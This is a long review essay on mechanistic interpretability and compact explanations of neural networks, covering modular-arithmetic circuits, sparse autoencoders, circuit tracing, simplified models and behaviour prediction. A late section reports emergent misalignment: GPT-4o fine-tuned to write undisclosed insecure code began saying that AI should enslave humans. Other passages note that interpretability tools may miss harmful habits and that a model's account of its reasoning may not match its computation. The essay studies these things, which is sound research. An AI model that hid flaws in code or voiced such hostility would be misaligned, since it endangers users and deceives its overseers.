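The best case for compact mechanisms comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. In this task, called modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had roughly 225,000 parameters. It had one layer of attention, which combines information from different positions in the input, and one layer of 512 neurons. After training on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, it answered nearly all the others correctly.

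The network places each number on a circle. It turns $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie. It does the same with $b$. The attention and the neurons then multiply these values and combine the products to get the position of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and similarly for $\sin(w(a+b))$. The last step gives every possible answer $c$ a score of

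$$\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

However, a single circle separates the answers poorly. With $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, barely less than 1. The network therefore used five circles and added their scores. The table shows the scores when all five circles have equal weight.

| Distance from the right answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
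|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

An answer off by 8 scores high on three of the circles but very low on the second. The highest-scoring wrong answers are those off by 16, which total 2.59. The right answer therefore leads by 2.41, compared with about 0.0015 on the first circle alone.

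To test this account, Nanda and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the five cosines to the network's output scores. The sum explained 95 percent of the variance. Using it in place of the real scores improved the predictions, reducing the loss on new pairs from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005, so the remaining 5 percent seems to be mostly noise. When they removed the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from what the neurons passed on, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

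The account is a little less complete for individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula with a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variance. Replacing those 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent, but the researchers left the other 79 unchanged.

The network first memorised its training examples, which took about 1,400 passes through the data. Its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until roughly 10,000 passes and then rose sharply, a pattern known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw the circles forming long before the jump. The networks learned to generalise only with some form of regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. This fits the idea that training can favour simple functions, although here the engineers added that preference through regularisation.

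### Other networks, other algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that networks can learn this task with different algorithms. Networks like Nanda's use one the researchers call the Clock. When the researchers stopped the attention layer from varying with the input, networks learned a different one, called Pizza.

A Pizza network adds the positions of $a$ and $b$ on the circle instead of multiplying them. The result is

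$$2\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Each sum has its own line through the centre, like the cuts across a pizza, and all pairs with that sum land on it, so the line determines the answer. But if $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other, the result lies close to the centre, where it is hard to tell which line it is on. The network must then rely on its other circles. A Clock network does not have this weakness, which lets researchers tell the two apart.

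For one Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the outputs from each circle. The Clock formula explained about 75 percent, even though it describes the wrong algorithm. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the Clock formula is partly faithful to the behaviour and unfaithful to the mechanism. A high share of explained variance is therefore weak evidence that a formula describes the right mechanism, unless researchers also check the intermediate steps. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in the training settings could switch a network from one algorithm to the other, and that some networks ran several at once.

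How different the algorithms are depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they are all versions of one more abstract procedure. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a different kind of network, an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures, also builds periodic features and combines them with the same trigonometric identities.

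*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication also use a compact mechanism. Earlier researchers had found that these networks used all the frequencies instead of a handful, which suggested a messier method, but they had analysed the networks in the wrong terms. With a prime modulus, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable number. For example, the powers of 3 leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 when divided by 7. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Multiplying numbers thus becomes adding exponents. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network uses only a few frequencies, as it does for addition.

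This is an example of Goodman's problem, since the same network looked complicated when described in one language and simple in another. It should make people slower to conclude that a network has no compact mechanism. But the discovery depended heavily on someone already knowing the right mathematics, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a language model computes.

### Understanding measured by proofs

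In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter test of understanding. If someone knows how a network works, they should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input, and a better understanding should allow a shorter proof.

They tried this on 151 tiny networks trained to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. A proof that runs the network on all of them gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. These networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof that uses this fact can check the attention and the copying separately, which takes far fewer steps.

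The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, but they guaranteed lower accuracy. The shortest proofs guaranteed far less than the networks' real accuracy, which was almost perfect. Their guarantees were low because the weights contain small irregularities that the explanation doesn't account for. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up.

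Nobody can inflate the proof's guarantee by choosing easy examples, so it is a useful measure of how much of the behaviour a compact account covers. By this measure, even a network that follows a one-sentence rule is only partly understood. A large language model has many more layers in which such errors could accumulate, so the method is unlikely to work on one soon.

Attempts to write proofs also expose gaps in an explanation. Earlier accounts of modular addition showed that the neurons' outputs contain the right waves but did not explain how the layer produces them. In a follow-up study of Pizza networks, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the quantity the network needs as the area under a curve, with each neuron acting like one thin rectangle in the sum.

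### How language models do arithmetic

Language models also learn arithmetic, but from text that covers many other subjects. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters answer questions such as 226 − 68. They found a "bag of heuristics", meaning a large number of neurons that each follow a partial rule, rather than a single algorithm.

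One neuron might respond to this question by raising the probability of every answer between 150 and 180, and another by raising the probability of every answer that ends in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both rules, and a few more overlapping rules are enough to single out 158. No rule gives the answer alone, and the order in which the model applies them doesn't matter.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for the model to give nearly the same answers. About nine in ten of these neurons matched a rule of a recognisable type, such as "the answer lies in this range" or "the answer is even". Switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a question caused more mistakes on it than switching off the same number of other neurons.

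This explanation therefore accounts for much of the model's behaviour, but it isn't compact. It is a list of up to several thousand rules for each operation, much like the tables of phrases in old translation programs. Someone who knew all the rules could still hardly predict which sums the model would get wrong without working through them.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found more structure in the same models. They reported in 2025 that three language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm. The helix combines a straight line with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, because a circle with a period of 10 tracks the last digit, and a neuron that responds to it would look like a rule about last digits. The language models' version is still messier than the one Nanda found, probably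 because their training doesn't specifically reward a clean method for addition.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

Reading neurons one at a time works poorly in large models if features are in superposition. Since 2023 the most popular remedy has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

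Here $h$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction and $f_i \ge 0$ is how strongly it is active. Training penalises the error of this approximation and the number or total strength of the active directions. Researchers then work out what each direction means by looking at the texts that activate it most.

In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and photographs, and when the researchers amplified it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and these accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in one layer's activations.

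That year, OpenAI used a different measure of coverage for an autoencoder with 16 million features from GPT-4. When OpenAI replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's approximation, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. By the corrected scaling law, a tenfold cut in computation would raise Chinchilla's loss by only about 0.08, or 4 percent. So the same approximation can look nearly perfect or quite poor depending on the measure, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi warned.

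In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Logan Riggs and Tegmark studied the part of a model's activations that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained. They could predict about half of this error from the activations with a simple linear formula, which means much of it is structured, not random noise. Larger autoencoders mostly failed on the same passages of text as smaller ones. Some of the error seemed different in kind and contained fewer undiscovered features than the rest. This suggests that adding more features will not remove all the error, perhaps because some of what the model represents is not a sum of sparse directions.

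The features an autoencoder finds also may not be the model's own. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations of one model, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders had about 131,000 features each but shared only 30 percent of them. An autoencoder can therefore describe a model usefully without giving the single correct list of its parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses the method already assumes that features are sparse and linear.

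In March 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. It had tried using them to detect harmful requests, but a much simpler classifier trained directly on a model's activations did better.

### Tracing circuits in a large model

A list of features still doesn't show how a model computes one feature from another. In *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, both from March 2025, Anthropic's researchers replaced the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features that are easier to interpret and that feed into one another. For a given prompt, they could draw a graph of which features caused others to activate and prune it to the most important features.

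For example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for state capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path that estimated the sum and another that computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

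These are real mechanisms in a commercial model, and the interventions are good evidence for them. However, the researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, a graph captures only a fraction of the computation, and understanding one took a few hours of work for prompts of only tens of words.

The replacement is also less accurate than it appears from the graphs. In a smaller model, the readable features alone predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. To make the graph for a prompt match the original exactly, the researchers add back the replacement's errors on that prompt as unexplained inputs. They also copy over the original's attention patterns, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another, which for some tasks is most of what one would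 want to know.

### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to train networks to be easier to understand. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on computer code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few enough connections for a person to follow.

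For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss on the task at about 0.15, which means a typical probability of 86 percent for the right answer. One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. One model does this with a small circuit. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string.

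Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall ability at predicting text. This suggests that some of the apparent complexity of ordinary networks comes from how they pack features together rather than from the task itself. But the tasks were chosen to be simple, and 20 small circuits cover very little of what even these models do.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers haven't been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. But they found that, at a given level of ability, larger sparse models had simpler circuits. If that trend continued, size might not be an obstacle to understanding, but nobody has tested it near the size of a commercial model.

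### A few dozen words at a time

The most surprising recent evidence for something compact in a large model comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to words the model is in a position to say. They calculated how a slight change in the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ would affect the final layer, both at that point and later in the text, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

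$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Multiplying a layer's activations by this matrix and then applying the model's normal output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens often name things that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" scores highly in the middle layers. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that needed an unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

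Only about 25 of these directions were meaningfully active at once. They never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations, but they had a disproportionately large effect on multi-step reasoning. In another test, the researchers split the average pattern of activations for an unstated concept into a part made up of word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as expected in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers kept the word directions from changing in response.

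Variance is therefore a bad guide to importance here, whereas the Clock formula's 75 percent made a wrong account look good. Interventions are more informative in both cases.

The word directions don't control everything the model does. When researchers gave it a Spanish passage, swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest word directions at every position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on multi-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice tests, sentiment judgements or finding an answer in a text. Anthropic says these directions are not involved in most of what a language model does, such as recalling simple facts or using correct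 grammar.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the method can name only concepts that have a single token, and that it produces a set of words without showing how they relate. They also don't know what causes a concept to appear there. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now works at Google DeepMind, wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* at Anthropic's request. He replicated the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory, but he expects this method to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and says it finds variables rather than algorithms.

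That last point matters a great deal for compact theories, because the rules that turn one set of words into the next could still be enormous. Physicists would be in a similar position if they knew to measure the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas but did not know that $PV = nRT$. Knowing the variables is still real progress, and may be the harder step.

(Much of the public argument over the paper has been about consciousness, because the term "global workspace" comes from a theory of conscious thought. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, Erik Hoel objects that the method can't provide a falsifiable test of it. This objection doesn't bear directly on whether swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer.)

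### Is the search misguided?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the field wrongly assumes large networks reduce to mechanisms a person can hold in mind. Their argument is simpler than Park and Ball's, which relied on computational irreducibility. They say that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or an organism, and that there is no reason to expect such systems to reduce in this way. They list methods that raised hopes and then disappointed, including sparse autoencoders. They recommend working from the top down, by studying patterns across many neurons that correspond to things people care about, such as honesty, and learning to detect and control them.

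The skeptics' best argument is that, after years of research, no one has a complete mechanistic account of any large model, or even of most of its individual abilities. Their argument from complexity is weaker, because flocks of birds and grids of spins are complex too, and simple theories can still predict some of their behavior. The results on multiplication also show that a mechanism can look complicated until someone finds the right description.

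Defenders can also reply that mechanistic explanations don't have to be complete to be useful. Biologists can't describe everything in a cell, but they know how DNA is copied, and partial knowledge like this has helped them develop drugs that work. The top-down and bottom-up approaches also overlap. Gurnee's group started top-down, from what a model might say, and ended up intervening on individual steps of its reasoning.

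The field has since split over what to aim for. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks as its main goal. It now prefers to choose a specific problem where it can measure progress, such as finding out why a model behaved strangely, and to try the simplest method first, which is often reading the model's written reasoning or asking it questions. The team thinks researchers had become too attached to elaborate tools whose benefits they hadn't tested.

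Gao defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks the field has made steady progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, and that circuit size at a fixed level of performance gives researchers a clear metric to improve. Debugging illustrates the case for ambition. A programmer who has found the cause of an error can say which other inputs it would affect, whereas changing things until the error message goes away may leave the fault in place.

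The pragmatic camp seems right about today's models, since only partial tools work on them. But these tools are much better at finding something than at ruling it out. If the word "manipulation" appears among a model's active directions while it is writing a polite email, an investigator has reason to look further. She learns much less from the absence of such a word because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, a harmful habit might become so well practised that, like fluent Spanish, it no longer passes through the word directions.

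## Do simplified accounts of a network predict its behaviour in new situations?

People want a simplified account of a network mainly to predict what the network will do in untested situations. Researchers usually check such an account by comparing it with the network on ordinary inputs. Agreement on those inputs is weak evidence that the account will hold in new situations, because an account can match the network on almost all inputs and still be wrong about nearly every input of one particular kind.

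Suppose that a simplified model gives the same answer as the network on 99 percent of a million ordinary inputs, so it is wrong about 10,000 of them. If the errors are spread evenly, the simplified model is about 99 percent reliable on every kind of input. But suppose that one rare kind makes up 1 percent of the inputs and accounts for 9,900 of the errors. The simplified model is then wrong about 99 percent of that kind. Overall agreement is

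$$(1-q)\,a_{\text{common}} + q\,a_{\text{rare}}$$

where $q$ is the share of rare inputs and each $a$ is the agreement on one kind. With $q = 0.01$ this comes to 99 percent. If circumstances change and half the inputs are of the rare kind, it drops to about 50 percent, although neither model has changed.

A larger test helps only if it includes the troublesome inputs. A kind of input that occurs once in a million has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of a million. Someone who wants the network to misbehave can also search for such inputs.

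### Simplified models of bracket matching

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured this problem in small language models. They trained the models on strings of 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten deep, and tested whether the models closed the brackets correctly. For example, after "([]{", the next closing bracket has to be "}".

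To get this right, a network must find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does so using attention, which computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key, for each position in the string. Each position attends most to the earlier positions whose keys best match its query. In these networks, the first layer roughly works out how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses that depth to find the right bracket.

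To simplify the second layer, Friedman and colleagues either kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most or replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small number of typical ones. Both methods relied on a sample of 1,000 training strings. They also tried a method that needed no data and made each position attend only to its best match.

Two simplified versions of a network underestimated how well it would handle unfamiliar strings of brackets. On new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets, a version with four directions gave almost exactly the same answers as the original network. On unfamiliar patterns, it disagreed with the original much more often, although the original was still nearly perfect. On strings nested more than ten deep, the original got about 75 percent right. A version with eight directions did badly at depths 11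 and 12, which the original could still handle.

The version that attended only to the best match had the opposite fault. It agreed closely with the original network except on deeply nested strings, where it did slightly better, so anyone relying on it would have overestimated the network's reliability.

The simplified versions seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. This can happen when a method keeps only the largest variation. Suppose a network represents two independent quantities, one always 10 or −10 and the other always 1 or −1. The first accounts for 99 percent of the variance, so the method will discard the second. If ordinary inputs require only the first, nobody will notice the loss until an input requires the second. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position,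 and more* (2024) demonstrates this in a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly when only two directions were kept, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

Friedman's group then trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java programs, and simplified one attention component at a time. The simplified versions agreed less often with the originals on programs in JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. The gap was widest for tasks that require precision, such as repeating a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in an unseen language, even though the researchers counted only cases that the original predicted correctly. But they found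 no clear gap for Java programs nested more deeply than those in training, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

A simplified model doesn't always mispredict the network when the inputs change, and it is hard to tell beforehand which changes will cause errors. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but only if researchers can guess what the new situations will be like. These networks were also small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could make the differences between the simplified model and the original network larger.

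### Did the orbit network learn Newton's law?

A simplified account can also be a sentence, such as "this network has learned Newtonian mechanics". That was a reasonable guess about the network that predicted orbits accurately but gave nonsensical forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained that network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variance in the planets' positions.

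Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics by giving it new tasks. Wolpert's theorem implies that every learner has to favour some patterns over others, and a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should favour patterns that depend on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The researchers made 100 small sets of examples in which the right answer was a simple function of these quantities, and trained a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave different answers for planets in nearly the same state, and similar answers for planets in very different states.

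Researchers summarised the network's force predictions with a program that searches for short formulas. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is one of the two masses, so distance had no effect. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time. The odd formulas probably don't describe anything the network computes, since a search program will fit some formula to almost any set of errors. But they show that the network had no single force law that it could apply to the new task.

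Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello, which nearly always proposed legal moves. When they trained a network to report the position of every piece, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. Someone who assumed that the network keeps track of the board would therefore predict its moves well, but would do poorly at predicting its answers to questions such as which player has more pieces.

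Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa's group presented the data. The group divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn from examples which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could hardly calculate distances or forces. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up.

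They then varied how many past positions the network could see. Two are enough in principle, because over a short time $\Delta t$ a planet's next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t^2$$

where $a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. When the network saw only two positions, a simple linear formula could read the force from its activations almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.999). When it saw 100, the same method recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). With a short memory the network seems to calculate like Newton, and with a long one it seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, like Kepler.

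The network with the long memory also predicted orbits better, so choosing a network by its accuracy on familiar orbits would have meant choosing the one further from Newton's law. The two networks' predictions should differ if, for instance, a passing star deflected the planet, because continuing the old ellipse would then give the wrong path. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian kind would predict such unfamiliar situations correctly. Reading a quantity from a network's activations also doesn't prove that the network uses it.

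### What physical constraints contribute

Three years before Vafa's experiment, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a neural network in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They used 30 years of NASA data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their network was built quite differently from Vafa's.

The program contained a small neural network that took two bodies and the displacement between them and output a vector, which served as the force. The program made the force on the second body equal and opposite to the force on the first, as Newton's third law requires. It calculated each body's acceleration by adding up the forces on it and dividing by an adjustable number for that body, which acted as its mass under Newton's second law. The network started with no information about the masses or how force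 depends on distance.

After training, Lemos and colleagues used 500 examples of the network's forces to search for a formula, trying more than 100 million. The best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

$$\vec F = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r$$

which is Newton's law, since the arrow $\vec r$ has length $r$ and cancels one of its three powers in the denominator. The network's estimates of the masses were wrong by about 9.1 percent on average. When the researchers put the formula in the network's place and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 percent.

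Because of the constraints, the researchers knew that one part of the program had to represent the force between two bodies, so they could study that part alone. Vafa's network had no such part, and its training rewarded any method that gave the right next position. Lemos and colleagues say their result was only possible because of these assumptions. They had supplied much of Newton's theory before they started, but the inverse-square law itself came from the data.

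The formula also predicted the planets' paths better than the network it came from. That makes it a better theory of the solar system, but it fails to predict the network wherever it corrects the network's mistakes. The simplified bracket network that attended only to the best match also differed from the original network by correcting its mistakes.

### Predicting errors from the training task

Some compact theories of language models don't describe their internals. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because language models mostly learn by predicting the next word of internet text, the probability of a text would affect their performance even on tasks where that probability should be irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher.

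By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

Only one decoding of a cipher is correct, so a perfect decoder could ignore how common each sentence is in ordinary text. But a network is never quite certain how well the letters fit a sentence. If they fit the correct sentence 20 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 50 times as common, the wrong one comes out 2.5 times as probable. In one case, the correct decoding was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

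McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the task is common on the internet and when the input and the correct answer are probable text, though they expected the input's probability to matter less than the answer's. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores.

| What varied | Task | More probable or common | Less probable or common |
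|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Correct answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Input | Encoding text in a simple cipher | 21% | 11% |

This is a good result for such a short theory, because someone who thought of GPT-4 as a program that either can or can't use the cipher would not have expected these differences. However, the theory predicts only that one kind of case will be harder than another, not how much harder it will be or which sentences the model will get wrong.

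A year later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested their published hypotheses on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on the cipher still rose from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. But on the original tests, it did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task. A difference reappeared when the researchers made two of the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort words that all began with the same letter. o1 also sometimes wrote much more reasoning for the rare version, even when it got nearly everything right.

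The hypothesis about probable answers, which the researchers had clearly stated in advance, therefore passed a test on a new kind of model. Their explanation of the improvement on rare tasks is weaker. They reasonably say that training for reasoning should make a model better at such tasks, but they had also allowed that o1 might lose the old weaknesses or keep them, so either result would have fitted the theory.

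It is also unclear how much of this is specific to predicting text. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on questions about causes. Seemingly arbitrary changes in wording and context often caused both to fail, and people and models made similar errors. People averaged only 71 percent. The tasks differ from McCoy's, but the results suggest that a model's sensitivity to wording isn't enough to show that next-word prediction is responsible.

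### Narrow training with broad effects

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a change in behaviour that they had not predicted, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

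Other researchers later suggested that this happened because the training had changed the model's persona. In June 2025 OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after similar training. One feature that had become more active normally responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying this feature made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the retrained model behave better.

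In 2026 researchers at Anthropic proposed a more general theory, the persona selection model. According to this theory, a language model learns from its training text to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Training a model to secretly write dangerous code makes it more likely to act maliciously elsewhere, because an assistant that writes such code is probably a malicious character. The same inference doesn't apply when the code is for a security class, because the assistant is then just being helpful.

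This explanation fits Betley's results well, but it came after them. People can usually think of a character who would behave as a model just has, so the explanation needs to be tested on cases where nobody knows the outcome. The experiments with features are better evidence, because researchers changed something and observed the effect. An even better test would be to predict, before training on new examples, whether the effects will be broad and which questions will bring them out.

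*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment caused by narrow training is broad but uneven across questions. It also gives some evidence that the activations a question produces before the training can predict how misaligned the answers to it will be afterwards. The idea that the model takes on a malicious character doesn't obviously account for this unevenness, so a useful theory may need both the character and some information about how the model already represents each question.

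### Testing explanations on new questions

Researchers can test an explanation by asking whether it helps someone predict what a model will do, a property called simulatability. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that explains that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That would be a foolish policy, but if the explanation is accurate, anyone can use it to predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will accept.

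*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the input, output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. The counterfactual form is more relevant to new situations, and the explanation is less likely to reveal the answer.

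Either form needs a baseline, because people can often guess the answer without help. The usual score is

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures how much explanations help by training one network to imitate another, with and without them. It uses only explanations that pick out parts of the input, because one written in ordinary language could reveal the answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests how well people and language models predict a model's answer to a counterfactual follow-up question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Little or no gain in accuracy may mean only that the first predictions were already good, while a drop means that the explanation misled the predictors.

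Using language models as the predictors is cheap but can make the test misleading. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of yes-or-no questions right, and the predictor knows all the right answers. The predictor can then predict the model's answers with 90 percent accuracy by always giving the right answer, without reading any explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass explanations in such tests.

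The results are mixed. In 2023 Edmund Mills and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation on a benchmark called ALMANACS. Averaged over all topics, none improved predictions of a model's behaviour compared with giving no explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* cites a 2025 study by Limpijankit and colleagues, who found that explanations help more on tasks that require a skill than on those that require knowledge. Harry Mayne and colleagues reported in 2026 that recent models' explanations of their own answers helped predict how the models would answer related questions. An explanation can help with prediction even if it leaves out most of the computation, just as a person's stated principles can help predict their choices.

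A compact account of behaviour can be tested in the same way even if it isn't expressed in words. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) assigns a single number to each case a model considers. The researchers estimate this number from three of the model's probability statements and use it to predict 13 yes-or-no decisions. They also estimate it from the decisions and predict the probability statements. They never use the answers they are predicting to estimate the number, and they compare this account with a larger one that uses two numbers per case. If the second number hardly improves the predictions, that is a good reason to keep the simpler account.

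### Internals and behaviour by the same standard

An account of a network's internals should also predict its behaviour better than a baseline that ignores them. For Friedman's bracket networks, the baseline might be "the network always picks the correct closing bracket". This is almost always true on unfamiliar patterns, so it predicts the network better there than the simplified version with four directions does. On deeply nested strings it is right only about 75 percent of the time, so an account of the internals could do better.

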